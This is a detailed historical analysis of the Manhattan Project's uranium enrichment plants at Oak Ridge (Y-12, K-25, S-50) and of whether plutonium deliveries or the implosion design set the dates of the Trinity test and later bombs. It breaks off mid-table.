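
Lawrence's estimates made the method look quicker and cheaper than it was. He expected ten calutrons, each with a current of 100 milliamperes, to produce four grams of enriched uranium a day by the autumn of 1942. Their combined current of one ampere could have yielded at most 1.5 grams of uranium-235 a day, so even if the machines had worked perfectly, the four grams would have been at most 38% uranium-235. Based on such figures, the committee then in charge recommended spending $12 million on a plant 25 times as large, to be ready before the autumn of 1943. Y-12 was built much larger than that, and by the end of 1945 it had cost about 40 times the recommended amount.

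Groves authorised construction on 5 November 1942 and immediately froze the design of the first units, without the pilot plant the committee had wanted. In January 1943, according to Atomic Archive's *The Y-12 Electromagnetic Plant*, he told the contractors to have the first racetrack running by 1 July and 500 tanks delivered by the end of the year. The design of the tanks was still changing, and the contractors learned only in March that they would also have to build a Beta stage.

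### Silver, buildings and workers

An Alpha racetrack held 96 calutrons and a Beta racetrack held 36, according to the Department of Energy's *Y-12 Beta-3 Racetracks*. The finished plant had nine Alpha and eight Beta racetracks, with 1,152 calutrons in total. Two of the Beta racetracks started up only after the war, so at most 1,080 calutrons could have enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

The magnets needed more copper than a country at war could spare, so the army borrowed silver from the Treasury. Reed's *Bullion to B-fields* describes how contractors melted down more than 14,000 tons of silver bars between October 1942 and September 1944 and made them into magnet coils and heavy conductors. The Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant's *Our Hidden Past* puts the loan at 14,700 tons, of which all but 67 went back after the war. Scientists used the rest until 1970 to separate isotopes for medical research.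 The silver kept the copper shortage from delaying the plant, but there was no such substitute for electronic tubes, generators and regulators. Atomic Archive's *Construction of Y-12* describes shortages of this equipment as the most serious threat to Groves's deadline.

By the Manhattan District's account, Y-12 had more than 200 buildings and cost more than $300 million to build, and the main contractor, Stone & Webster, interviewed about 400,000 people to find its workers. Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak subsidiary, ran the plant. The plant's workforce peaked at 22,842 in May 1945, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Honoring Our Past, Securing Our Future*. Y-12 was then shipping about 236 grams of enriched uranium a day, so it employed almost a hundred people for each gram of daily output.

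### The start-up

Workers broke ground on 18 February 1943, and the first racetrack was ready for trial operation on 1 November, four months after Groves's deadline. It failed within weeks. Atomic Archive's *Shakedown at Y-12* lists leaking tanks, broken welds, faulty circuits and frequent operator mistakes. The magnets pulled the 14-ton tanks out of line. Worst of all, rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves arrived on 15 December and shut the racetrack down. The army shipped the coils back to the manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers. Groves hoped cleaning would be enough, but according to the Manhattan District, Allis-Chalmers had to rewind them. The repairs took about four months.

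The second Alpha track started in mid-January 1944 and did little better, although the engineers had taken precautions against dirty oil. All of its tanks ran at least briefly, but parts failed faster than maintenance crews could replace them. The plant counts 27 January as its formal start. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Operations start and shipments begin*, even that day's run revealed dirt in pipes that had to be perfectly clean.

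By the end of February this track had produced about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12%. In March an army lieutenant dressed as a salesman left for Chicago by train with the first shipment in a case strapped to his arm. Los Alamos could use it for experiments, but it contained only 24 grams of uranium-235. Berkeley Lab treats the 200 grams as the track's full share of a target of one kilogram a month. If so, the target bore little relation to the amount a bomb needed. At a kilogram of 12% uranium a month, the plant would have taken 35 years to collect the 51 kg of uranium-235 in the Hiroshima weapon.

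The first Beta building opened on 11 March, but its beams were so poorly focused that the Berkeley team had to redesign the sources completely. In April the first four Alpha tracks, including the rebuilt one, began running together, which Atomic Archive calls "a full four months late". Output still fell well short of the forecasts.

### How output rose

Between early 1944 and the following winter, Y-12's output of uranium-235 rose about 300-fold, from half a gram a day to about 157 grams. New machines account for only a small part of the increase. In January 1944 one Alpha track was working, with two beams in each of its 96 tanks. By the winter there were nine tracks with about 2,700 beams, 14 times as many. Each beam therefore yielded about 20 times as much, even though the winter figure counts only the uranium that remained after the Beta stage. Slightly enriched feed from other plants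 contributed little before February 1945.

Some of the gain came from better design. Theorists in Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley worked out how to shape the magnetic field with iron plates so that ions leaving the source at wider angles still met at the collector, which let each source deliver more of them. Putting several beams in one tank made better use of the expensive magnets, once the Berkeley team had learned to stop the beams from disturbing one another. The four tracks that Groves added in September 1943, called Alpha II, had four beams in each tank and kept the source at a high positive voltage to allow stronger beams. Atomic Archive's *Design Changes at Y-12* lists fewer insulator failures among the expected benefits, but the large insulators under the Alpha II sources kept breaking, and production suffered for months until a better porcelain arrived.

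Lawrence would have kept changing the design, and Groves refused at least one improvement he wanted. A better machine that arrived late and had its own faults might have produced less by the summer of 1945 than a worse one that operators already understood.

The rest of the gain came from running the machines better. Scientists from Berkeley operated the first calutrons, then handed them over to Tennessee Eastman's operators, most of them young women from the surrounding countryside with no physics training. Nichols, by then the army's chief engineer on the project, noticed that the women were producing more than the scientists. He and Lawrence agreed to a race between the two groups, which the women won. Nichols said the scientists could not resist investigating every small movement of the dials, while the operators kept the beam steady. Better maintenance and chemical recovery also helped.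 Atomic Archive's *Progress at Oak Ridge* credits both for the more reliable running in the winter of 1944–45, when the tracks were still producing less than their designers had intended.

In July 1945 the calutron operators hurried the last uranium for the Hiroshima bomb out of the machines. Bob Ellingson, who trained operators, recalled in the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Bob Ellingson remembers* that runs normally lasted 70 to 100 hours, but that month his superiors told him to shut down every machine with more than 20 hours of good beam and send the product for processing. If the runs were evenly staggered, this would have brought forward less than two days' output, or well under a kilogram. Rushing such a small amount suggests that Los Alamos was waiting for uranium, although Ellingson gave this account decades later.

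### Why the machines closed

The calutrons' advantage was an early start, and it disappeared once the K-25 gaseous diffusion plant worked. K-25 could make more enriched uranium at lower cost, according to the National Park Service. By August 1945 its output was enriched enough to feed the Beta machines directly. This made the Alpha machines unnecessary, and Tennessee Eastman shut them down in September. In December 1946 Groves closed all the Beta tracks except those in one building, and the workforce fell from 22,000 to 1,600.

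Ellingson stayed on to help scientists make the remaining calutrons competitive. He recalled that they raised productivity tenfold, then learned they would need another tenfold increase just to stay close to K-25, and gave up. How he measured productivity is unclear, and richer feed may explain part of the increase. Still, his account is evidence that the wartime machines had been running well below what their buildings and magnets allowed.

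### How much of the delay was learning time

The second generation of buildings helps to separate construction time from the time spent learning to run the plant. The first Alpha building took eight and a half months, from February to November 1943. The first Alpha II building, which was larger, took eight months, from November 1943 to July 1944, according to the Manhattan District, even though the builders had experience and a simpler, rectangular layout to install. Construction therefore seems to have needed about eight months, at least with the labour and equipment available. After the first track was completed, almost all the time went into learning to run the plant, as staff dealt with shorted coils, moving tanks, poor Beta beams, broken insulators and uranium lost in the chemistry.

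By a rough calculation, the troubles inside the plant delayed the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by three to four months. From 19 November 1944 to 4 March 1945, Y-12's nine Alpha tracks together supported shipments of about 157 grams of uranium-235 a day. Suppose every track had worked that well from the start, with the first four running from January 1944, as planned, and the other five joining between July and October. If all the tracks were equally productive, Y-12 would have shipped the bomb's 51 kg by about 19 March 1945. If their output was proportional to the number of beams, the date would have been about 15 April. The second assumption is more realistic, because the first four tracks each had half as many beams as the others. Oak Ridge actually shipped the last of the uranium in mid-July. The calculation may understate the delay, because the winter's output was still below design.

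It also leaves the buildings and their dates unchanged. With a better estimate of the material needed, Groves could have ordered the Alpha II tracks at the start instead of seven months later, but Stone & Webster probably could not have built both sets at once while it was short of skilled workers and the manufacturers were short of generators.

The pilot plant that Groves skipped would probably not have saved the three or four months. Berkeley did build a full-scale prototype of the plant's units, which Smyth calls invaluable for testing and training. But it was approved at about the time Groves ordered the first plant units, and it was running by April 1943, about five months later. If Groves had waited for its results before settling the design, he would have lost at least as much time as he could have saved, and the prototype did not reveal the rust in the coils.

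## The K-25 barrier, the S-50 plant and the linking of three processes

Engineers could improve the calutrons while operators ran them, but the gaseous diffusion plant could not start without a porous barrier that nobody yet knew how to make in quantity. In December 1942 the army hired the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg to design and build the plant, without asking for a guarantee that it would work. Kellogg set up a separate company for the job, Kellex, headed by Kellogg vice-president Percival Keith. The plant's code name, K-25, combined the K of Kellex with 25, the wartime code for uranium-235.

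### What the barrier had to do

A barrier separates isotopes only if its holes are narrower than the distance a gas molecule usually travels before hitting another. The molecules then pass through one at a time, and the lighter ones, which move faster, get through slightly more often. Gas flows through wider holes in bulk, so the isotopes stay mixed. The holes therefore had to be uniform as well as small, since a few large ones would let through a lot of unseparated gas.

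The other requirements conflicted with this one. A thin sheet full of holes lets gas through quickly, but it breaks easily, and the pumps would press gas against it continuously. Uranium hexafluoride, the only uranium compound that turned to gas readily enough, corrodes most metals and reacts with moisture to form a solid that can block the holes. Nickel resisted it, so the barrier had to be nickel. The plant also needed acres of uniform barrier, so making one good sheet in a laboratory was not enough.

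By the end of 1941 a single-stage unit had shown that gaseous diffusion worked in principle by slightly separating the two uranium isotopes, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter X. The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*. James Stowers, the army officer in charge of K-25, described an early barrier in the Nuclear Museum's *James C. Stowers's Interview*, recorded in 1965. The Columbia University physicist John Dunning brought the first sheet to a staff meeting and announced that his laboratory had solved the problem. The sheet broke in half when Stowers picked it up and flicked it lightly.

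The rest of the plant was also hard to build, but engineers solved its problems within months. Stowers wrote that every part that touched the gas had to be as airtight as a light bulb. Making all the pipes and tanks of solid nickel would have used up the national supply, so Chrysler and a small New Jersey firm learned to coat steel with a thin layer of it. The pumps required a bigger advance, because no company had made more than about one similar pump a week, and K-25 needed up to thirty a day, some twice the usual size. Two manufacturers told Keith that it was impossible. Allis-Chalmers agreed to try, and the army built it a new factory between February and June 1943, before anyone had finished designing the seal that would keep the gas in.

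Pump production then stalled because inspectors sent every faulty one back down the line. Stowers ordered the company to ship all the pumps and arranged for Oak Ridge to repair the faulty ones. Output climbed to forty a day without any improvement to the pump itself.

### A building without a barrier

In March 1943 the plan was for K-25 to make a kilogram a day of uranium enriched to 90%. In August, with no usable barrier, Groves told the project's oversight committee that gaseous diffusion probably could not exceed about 50% enrichment. Five days later the army authorised only the sections needed to reach 36%. As Gosling explains, this removed the upper part of the plant, the most troublesome, from the plan and was part of the same decision that doubled Y-12. Y-12's calutrons would further enrich the uranium from K-25.

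Work began on the main site on 20 October 1943. The same day, in New York, Keith proposed giving up the barrier that Columbia was developing. Clarence Johnson, who worked in Kellogg's laboratory, had combined Columbia's improvements with a nickel-powder barrier from a subsidiary of Union Carbide, the chemical company that would run K-25. His version was better than either, though still not good enough. Harold Urey, who directed the Columbia laboratory, feared that the change would destroy its morale. Groves at first continued development of both barriers. He also called in British specialists, who thought Johnson's potentially superior but judged that Keith would need something close to a miracle to have it in a working plant within a year. Groves chose Johnson's barrier on 16 January 1944.

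By then the Houdaille-Hershey company had begun to equip a former car-bumper factory in Decatur, Illinois, to make the Columbia barrier. Machines were to produce that barrier in a continuous ribbon, but workers had to make the new one in small pieces and move each piece by hand from step to step. Stowers recalled that the army had planned a modest extension with perhaps a hundred workers. The plant ended up covering several acres and, as he remembered it, employing about 20,000 people. That number seems high, since the construction force at K-25 peaked at about 25,000, but the work clearly became far more labour-intensive.

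The new process also required more plating equipment than the whole industry had ever used in a five-year period. It required hydrogen too, and the only American firm that made suitable machines had sold three to the Soviet Union. The army stopped the sale and sent the machines to Decatur. When production still fell behind, the army put Union Carbide in charge of the factory.

Only 5% of the new barrier samples were acceptable at first, and 45% by April 1944. The first section of K-25 was ready for test runs on 17 April, but there were no barriers to put in it. Atomic Archive's *Question Marks* describes the plant as a potential white elephant that summer.

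Groves had abandoned the Columbia barrier, which a factory was already half equipped to make, for one that hardly anyone could yet make. Engineers had worried most about the Columbia barrier's brittleness in the plant's upper stages. It might have been adequate for a plant limited to the lower stages, and slight enrichment later proved useful. But Stowers said flatly that the material was no good, and if the barrier had broken up inside a sealed plant, repairs would have taken months.

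### The largest building in the world

K-25 was a four-storey, U-shaped building half a mile long that enclosed more space than the Pentagon. Workers got around it by bicycle, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The K-25 Plant*. It contained 2,892 stages, each with a pump and a tank filled with barrier, and the gas passed from one stage to the next. To go from natural uranium to 36%, the plant had to multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 79. That is an average gain of 0.15% per stage, half the theoretical 0.3%. Part of the difference arises because a plant always gains less per stage while operators are drawing product from it, and because some stages only recover uranium-235 from the waste.

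K-25 cost $512 million by the end of 1945, more than any other part of the project. By the end of 1946 construction workers had put in 110 million hours at the site, including the K-27 extension, or roughly 46,000 years of work at 2,400 hours a year. J. A. Jones, the main building contractor, ran a camp for 15,000 people next to the site because nobody could commute over the local roads. Employment on the site peaked in May 1945, after the first sections had begun to produce and less than three months before Hiroshima.

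K-25 could open in parts because Kellex had divided it into groups of six stages that operators could run separately or join together. Union Carbide took over part of the building in August 1944 and trained its operators using nitrogen. The contractor finished the first 60 stages by the end of the year. Between 400 and 600 people spent eight months testing for leaks. K-25 began processing uranium in February 1945 and sent its first product to the calutrons in March. The product's uranium-235 content rose from 1.1% in April to 7% in June and 23% in September. The Manhattan District dates full operation to 15 August, the day after Japan surrendered.

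K-25 then performed better than its designers had predicted. The Manhattan District gives several reasons, including that pressure surges in the gas had much less effect than expected and that the barrier separated the isotopes better than the designers had assumed. Kellex had therefore underestimated how well the barrier would work and, in 1943, how hard it would be to make.

### The Navy's process

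The physicist Philip Abelson began studying thermal diffusion in 1940 and joined the Naval Research Laboratory the next year. His apparatus, as he described it in the Nuclear Museum's *The S-50 Plant*, consisted of three pipes, one inside another. Steam heated the innermost pipe, water cooled the outside, and liquid uranium hexafluoride filled the narrow space between. The lighter isotope rose along the hot wall, and the heavier one sank. The water pumps were the only moving parts. Abelson also worked out how to make uranium hexafluoride in quantity, and the Columbia researchers used what he made in their early work on gaseous diffusion.

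The navy wanted enriched uranium for submarine engines. In March 1942, however, Roosevelt had excluded it from the bomb project on the advice of Vannevar Bush, who got on better with the secretary of war than with the admirals. Groves visited Abelson's pilot plant in September 1942 and thought the navy lacked urgency. According to the Department of Energy, he then lost touch with the work there.

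Thermal diffusion also faced technical objections. In January 1943 a group of reviewers calculated that a plant using it alone to make a kilogram a day of uranium enriched to 90% would need 21,800 columns, take 18 months to build and cost about $75 million. The plant would then have to run for 600 days before the enrichment at the top settled, so it could deliver nothing before 1946. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column* (2025), Groves gave a different reason, the enormous demand for steam, and put the minimum cost at about $2 billion. Both estimates were for a plant that did all the enrichment by thermal diffusion.

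One of the reviewers, the engineer Eger Murphree, suggested instead that thermal diffusion might replace the lower stages of K-25. The committee rejected the idea. In September 1943 it stopped allocating uranium hexafluoride to the navy, which could only exchange its enriched material for unenriched gas.

The navy went ahead anyway and in January 1944 started building a larger pilot plant, with 102 columns, at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. News of it reached Oppenheimer early that year. Abelson recalled passing his results to William Parsons, a naval officer at Los Alamos, at a Washington theatre. Oppenheimer saw that if operators ran the columns side by side instead of in sequence, they could make 12 kg a day of uranium enriched to 1% uranium-235. On 28 April he told Groves that feeding this uranium to Y-12 might raise its output by 30 or 40%, many months before K-25 was due to help.

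### A plant in 69 days

Groves's advisers found Oppenheimer's estimate optimistic but his reasoning sound, and they recommended a full-scale plant, which Groves approved on 24 June 1944. They expected construction to take six months, but Groves gave the contractor, H. K. Ferguson, four and demanded that the first columns run within 75 days. To save time, Ferguson built the plant, called S-50, as 21 copies of the Philadelphia unit, with 2,142 columns in all. Workers broke ground on 9 July, and the first unit ran on 16 September, 69 days later.

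This speed depended on steam from the neighboring K-25 power station. The station had been designed to supply the diffusion plant, which was not yet ready to run, so S-50 could take the station's entire output. As K-25's stages started up, the two plants began to compete for steam, and in February 1945 the army approved a separate boiler house with surplus boilers from the navy's escort ships. The boiler house started up in July, too late to matter much for the Hiroshima bomb. The 21,800-column plant that the reviewers considered in 1943 would have been ten times as large as S-50.

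Haste caused other problems. On 2 September a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded at the Philadelphia plant, where S-50's operators were training, and killed two men. When the crew at Oak Ridge started the first unit, steam escaped loudly, but the manager kept it running. Leaks held production to less than 5 kg in October and repeatedly stopped units over the winter. By June 1945 S-50 was making 5.8 tonnes a month of uranium containing between 0.85 and 0.9% uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in nature.

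### The chain in numbers

Such a small improvement is valuable because the current in a calutron's beam limits how many uranium atoms the machine can move in a day, and most of that current carries uranium-238. If the feed contains 0.9% uranium-235, each ampere carries 1.9 grams of uranium-235 a day, 27% more than the 1.5 grams from natural uranium, with no extra magnets, electricity or operators.

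The next table applies this sum to the successive products of the chain. The National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* lists these as up to 0.9% uranium-235 from S-50, then 1.1%, 7% and 23% from K-25. The table shows how much uranium-235 a perfect machine would collect. The fourth column assumes that one calutron stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 24.6, the factor that takes natural uranium to 15%. The last column uses the separative-work formula with 0.3% left in the waste, as in the earlier calculation for the Hiroshima bomb.

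| Feed for the calutrons | Uranium-235 per ampere per day | Compared with natural uranium | Enrichment after one calutron stage | Share of the bomb's separative work already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 1.5 g | 1 | 15% | 0% |
| S-50, 0.9% | 1.9 g | 1.3 | 18% | 13% |
| K-25 in April 1945, 1.1% | 2.3 g | 1.5 | 22% | 23% |
| K-25 in June 1945, 7% | 15 g | 10 | 65% | 78% |
| K-25 in September 1945, 23% | 49 g | 32 | 88% | 92% |

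Oppenheimer's 30 to 40% matches the first of these steps closely, since feed at 1% contains 41% more uranium-235 than natural uranium.

Richer feed also raised output at the second stage of Y-12, so the bottleneck did not simply move from the Alpha to the Beta machines. A Beta calutron works under the same limit on current, so if the Alpha machines deliver uranium enriched to 18% instead of 15%, each Beta beam collects about a fifth more uranium-235. The gain was not quite proportional because the chemists still lost some uranium between runs, and the same loss took more uranium-235 as the feed became richer.

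Once K-25's product reached about 20%, it could skip the Alpha machines, and one pass through the Beta machines brought it to bomb grade. The table also shows that the processes suited different stages of enrichment. Enriching to 23% in K-25 would have done 92% of the separative work in the Hiroshima bomb. The remainder needed far fewer calutrons because so little uranium was left to process.

The Manhattan District notes that operators could run K-25 to produce more uranium at a lower concentration or less at a higher one. In the winter of 1944–45, Kenneth Nichols drew up a feed schedule to run the three processes in tandem, as Gosling describes. At first, S-50's product went directly to Y-12. In the spring, it began going to K-25 instead, and K-25's product went to Y-12.

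### How much time the chain saved

The best-known estimate is that S-50 brought forward the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by about a week. The gain was small because the plant was late. S-50 reached full output only in June, and its uranium still had to pass through K-25, two stages of calutrons and the chemical processing in between. Y-12 shipped the last of the bomb's uranium in mid-July.

Wellerstein's shipment figures imply a rough upper limit of two months on the time saved by K-25 and S-50 together. By 4 March 1945 Y-12 had shipped about 20 kg of uranium-235, and over the previous fifteen weeks it had averaged 157 grams a day, nearly all from natural uranium. At that rate it would have shipped another 31 kg by about 16 September, but it did so by about 17 July. Richer feed from K-25 and S-50 can account for only part of the difference, because Y-12 must also have been running better.

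The later shipments fit the growth of K-25. Y-12's average daily shipments rose by 44% in the eight weeks to mid-July and by another 86% in the next four weeks. The steepest rise followed K-25's move to 7% enrichment, after the delay expected for material that had to pass through several more steps. Breakdowns or new machines could also have affected shipments, but only if they came in the same weeks.

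### An idea that could have come earlier

In early 1943, about seventeen months before Groves approved S-50, Murphree had proposed using thermal diffusion for the lowest stage of enrichment. The British theory of separative work, from 1941 and 1942, already supported his proposal, because it implied that most of the separative work in an enrichment plant is done at the lowest enrichments. Groves later wrote that if he had appreciated the possibilities of thermal diffusion, he would have started much sooner and built a larger and better plant, with an appreciable effect on production in June and July 1945.

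By the same figures, if S-50 had supplied all of Y-12's feed at 0.86% from the beginning, the calutrons would have collected about 21% more uranium-235. Y-12's actual shipments passed 42 kg of uranium-235 around 11 June. With 21% more, Y-12 would have shipped 51 kg by then, enough for the bomb, about five weeks earlier than it did. This estimate is generous because it assumes that S-50 could have supplied every calutron from the start of operation in early 1944.

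In practice, an earlier S-50 would have needed its own steam supply, because the first boiler at the K-25 power station did not start until April 1944. It would also have competed for copper and nickel, which the reviewers had listed as scarce. And in early 1943 the planners expected Y-12 to produce enough by itself. A quarter more output did not seem to justify a new plant until Los Alamos had raised its estimate of the uranium needed and the calutrons had performed worse than expected.

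A deeper reason was that planners designed each process to be independent because nobody knew which would succeed. According to the Manhattan District, they kept to this policy until more than one process was reasonably certain to work. A plant that relied on another plant's product would fail if the other failed. The policy was sensible while the methods were untried, but it led reviewers to judge each method by whether it could make bomb-grade uranium alone, a test that thermal diffusion failed, and to give little weight to how it could help the others.

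The planners were slow to give up the idea of K-25 as an independent plant. Their plans made it a feed plant in August 1943, yet in January 1945 the army authorised Kellex to build further sections that would raise its enrichment to 85%. The army cancelled these sections in March and decided to integrate K-25 with Y-12, because it now judged that the two together would succeed sooner than either alone. It replaced the planned top sections with K-27, which enlarged the bottom of the plant.

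### Build time and learning time

K-27 shows how long a diffusion plant took when its builders already knew the design. The army had insisted on a near-exact copy of a section of K-25. Workers broke ground on 3 April 1945, and the first units ran on 28 September, 178 days later. K-25's first section had taken 180 days from the start of work on the main site to readiness for test runs. The builders of 1943 were therefore about as fast as those of 1945, although they had less experience.

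The two plants differed in the time they took after that. K-27 began processing uranium in the middle of December, 79 days after its first units ran. On the same timetable, K-25 would have started in early July 1944, but it started about seven months later, in February 1945. Most of that gap was learning time, spent finding a barrier, re-equipping the Decatur factory, and learning to find and stop leaks. The comparison favors K-27, which was smaller and could draw on trained workers, a finished power station and factories that already made its parts. The project would have had to build those factories even with perfect knowledge, so part of the seven months was build time.

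The upper stages may have lost much less time. In August 1943 Kellex promised 5% uranium by 1 June 1945 and 15% by 1 July. A year later, after the barrier crisis, it had moved those dates back only to 10 June and 1 August. Perhaps Kellex had expected trouble with the barrier and allowed for it. Or perhaps the building was so large, with 25,000 people still working on it in May 1945, that the richer product would not have come before that summer anyway. In that case, a barrier ready in 1943 would have given the calutrons slightly enriched feed months sooner, but the 7% and 23% feed hardly any sooner.

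For S-50, the wait for approval is much easier to separate from the time spent on construction. No construction took place during the seventeen months between Murphree's suggestion and Groves's approval. Construction then took 69 days to the first unit and about eight months to full operation, with some of those eight months lost to leaks.

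## Whether plutonium or the implosion design set the Trinity and Nagasaki dates

By the middle of May 1945 the gun-type uranium bomb was ready except for its uranium, which Oak Ridge finished shipping only in July. The May date comes from Sublette's *Chronology For The Origin Of Atomic Weapons* (1997), which draws mostly on *Critical Assembly*, a technical history of Los Alamos. Metalworkers began casting before all the uranium had arrived, and finished one of the bomb's two uranium pieces on 3 July. Crews on Tinian completed the bomb on 31 July, and a typhoon near Japan then delayed the attack for several days.

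The plutonium bomb is harder to judge because its design and its material were both unfinished in the spring of 1945.

### Plutonium received at Los Alamos

Wellerstein read weekly figures from a graph of Los Alamos's plutonium receipts that the Centers for Disease Control published in 2010. His last reading, 27.6 kg on 29 August, almost matches the 27.5 kg in a report from that day. The next table compares some of his readings with the progress of the bomb, assuming 6.2 kg for each core.

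| Date in 1945 | Plutonium received (total) | Cores' worth | State of the implosion bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | 0.7 kg | 0.1 | Moulds for the explosives more than three weeks overdue |
| 30 May | 6.4 kg | 1.0 | Moulds finished; critical-mass tests with plutonium start the next day |
| 13 June | 8.8 kg | 1.4 | Full-size core tested the day before |
| 27 June | 12.5 kg | 2.0 | Core design confirmed on 24 June |
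| 11 July | 16.2 kg | 2.6 | Explosives for Trinity selected on 10 July; its core leaves Los Alamos |
| 25 July | 17.1 kg | 2.8 | Courier signs for the Nagasaki core |
| 1 August | 18.7 kg | 3.0 | Third core still to be made |
| 15 August | 24.3 kg | 3.9 | Japan has surrendered |

Los Alamos had received enough plutonium for one core by 30 May, and its physicists were testing two full-size halves 13 days later, which is a reasonable estimate of the time needed to turn a core's worth of plutonium into metal parts. The chemists and metallurgists had worked out how to do this only just before plutonium began to arrive in quantity in May, according to Atomic Archive's *Freezing Weapon Design*.

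The tests also tied up plutonium while they lasted. The physicists placed larger and larger spheres of it in a mock-up of the bomb to find the critical mass. This used up hardly any plutonium, because metalworkers could recast each sphere afterwards.

### Implosion from July 1944

When Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun because of plutonium-240, it had no workable implosion design to replace it. On 20 July 1944 Oppenheimer ordered that implosion receive "all possible priority" (Carr 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). Within weeks he had reorganised the laboratory around it, with one new division to design the bomb and another to develop its explosives. Hopes were still low. According to the *Chemistry and Metallurgy* part of the laboratory's official history, a third division was told to investigate another way of assembling plutonium that had only a slim chance of working.

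An explosion spreads outward from where it starts, but the blast in an implosion bomb has to reach the core from all sides at once. To achieve this, the laboratory used explosive lenses, blocks of explosives that redirect the blast inward, much as a glass lens bends light. Nobody had an adequate theory of these lenses, so the explosives division, under the chemist George Kistiakowsky, worked by trial and error. Sublette writes that it used more than 20,000 test lenses in the last year of the project and rejected many times that number.

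The first successful lens tests came in December. At the end of February 1945 Groves met the laboratory's leaders, and they froze the programme around lenses and a solid core, although they had not yet proved either. Their schedule called for the lens moulds to arrive by 2 April, a full-scale test by 1 May, and Trinity on 20 July. A new group, the Cowpuncher Committee, was to "ride herd" on the work.

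The moulds were finished only in May. The outside firms that had the order could not make them, so the laboratory's own machinists had to work out how and then teach the firms. The machine shops were also short of staff, and a third of the 219 machinists recruited in November and December had left by January. A fire in one shop that month added about a week at most to the delay. Nearly all of the delay therefore came from learning how to make the moulds.

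According to Carr, the laboratory first tested a complete implosion on 14 July, using a copy of the Trinity bomb without plutonium. The test took place two days before Trinity and about ten weeks later than the February schedule had planned. There were not enough sound explosive castings for both bombs, and Kistiakowsky spent most of a night repairing faulty ones himself. The first results suggested that the implosion would be too weak. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, rechecked the data within hours and concluded that Trinity would probably work.

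### The case for the design

This sequence supports the view that the design was the binding constraint. Los Alamos had enough plutonium for a core 47 days before Trinity and a full-size core 34 days before it, but was still having trouble with the explosives in the final week. In his memorandum of 23 April, Groves blamed scientific difficulties for the loss of the implosion bomb expected in late spring and did not mention a shortage of plutonium. The official history also attributes that spring's delays mainly to the difficulty of getting good lens moulds.

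The plutonium deliveries are strong evidence against the claim about late spring. Two days after Groves signed his memorandum, Los Alamos had received 0.7 kg, about a ninth of a core. By 23 May it had 4.5 kg. Even with a finished design in April, the laboratory would have had no core before about 12 June. It could have held a test in mid-June, at the very end of spring, but it would not have had a second core for a bomb until July.

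One delay that the official history attributes to the moulds also looks more like the result of a plutonium shortage. Physicists tested the full-size core on 12 June, more than two weeks late. Late moulds for explosives can hardly have delayed a metal core, and its plutonium had arrived only about two weeks before the test.

This reply assumes that a bomb needed about 6 kg of plutonium, but the amount depended on the design, as Groves had noted in April. With a design that needed half as much, the laboratory would have had enough for a core by 16 May. The reply also covers only the months up to early June, so it cannot explain why Los Alamos, which had a full-size core on 12 June, did not hold the test until 16 July.

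The better argument for plutonium is that the planners seem to have chosen their dates to match its delivery. Brown and Borovina (2021), in *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System*, write that the July 1945 deadline was set to match the first significant quantity of plutonium from the reactors. This fits Groves's memorandum, in which he expected "sufficient material" for a first test in early July, allowed for a second test by 1 August, and promised a bomb every ten days from late August. These dates look like a delivery schedule for plutonium, although the first core's worth arrived about a month before he needed it. If Hanford had been due to deliver the previous winter, the planners would presumably have set an earlier deadline for the implosion design too.

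Los Alamos probably could not have met an earlier deadline. Implosion already had priority for staff, and the moulds still arrived at least a month late. In April the shortening schedule had forced the laboratory to abandon its other lines of implosion work and leave a standby programme to a group at the California Institute of Technology. More pressure might have saved some time, but there is little sign that the explosives division had spare capacity.

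### Why the test moved to 16 July

In March the laboratory set Trinity for 4 July, although its leaders already doubted that they could meet that date. The test took place on 16 July, twelve days after the March target but four days before the 20 July date assumed in the February schedule. According to the *Weapon Physics Division* part of the official history, the leaders soon saw that 4 July was unrealistic because the moulds were late and the schedule for producing plutonium was tight.

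Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, dates the next change to 9 June (Bainbridge 1976, *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test*). The new date was 13 July, which the Cowpuncher Committee considered the earliest possible, with 23 July as the probable one. On 30 June every division leader told the committee the earliest date his work could be ready, and the committee moved the test to 16 July. The official history attributes this last change to the wish to include some important experiments. Plutonium is an unlikely cause, since Los Alamos had by then received enough for two cores.

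The test site was a further constraint. Bainbridge explains in *Trinity* (1976), his full report on the test, that preparations almost stopped between August 1944 and the end of February 1945 because all but two of the men in the section preparing the test moved to the bomb's detonation system and other urgent work. In the spring his team had to lay more than 20 miles of road and wire up a laboratory in the desert. It also rehearsed with 100 tons of conventional explosive on 7 May, and could not spend longer on the rehearsal without delaying the real test.

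Until March, the plans for the site also reflected a fear of running out of plutonium. The laboratory had ordered a 214-ton steel vessel, called Jumbo, to contain the plutonium if the bomb failed. Bainbridge writes that the planners decided not to use it partly because the expected output of plutonium had risen. They had also become more confident in the bomb, and the vessel would have spoiled most of the measurements.

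The Potsdam conference then kept the test date from slipping. According to Carr, Groves ordered the test for 16 July so that President Truman would know whether he had a working bomb when he met Stalin and Churchill. Hoddeson and Westfall (1993) write in *The Test at Trinity* that keeping to the schedule became paramount once Truman had announced the meeting. The project's meteorologist preferred 18 to 21 July and had listed the 16th only as a possibility. Without Potsdam, the test might well have taken place up to a week later, closer to the date that the committee had thought probable in June. To meet the earlier date, the laboratory accepted a bomb that had undergone less testing.

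An earlier implosion design would have brought Trinity forward by only two and a half to four weeks. The core left Los Alamos five days before the test. If everything else had been ready, the test could have taken place about five days after the core design was confirmed on 24 June, or around 29 June. Skipping part of that confirmation might have allowed a test as early as 17 June. Bainbridge's team would have had two and a half to four weeks less to prepare the site. Plutonium would have been the constraint on any test before 17 June.

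### How much time each core had to spare

The next table makes the same calculation for the two later bombs, comparing the date each core left with the date 13 days after Los Alamos had received enough plutonium for it.

| Core | Enough plutonium received | Earliest core at 13 days | Left Los Alamos | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | 30 May | 12 June | 11 July | 29 days |
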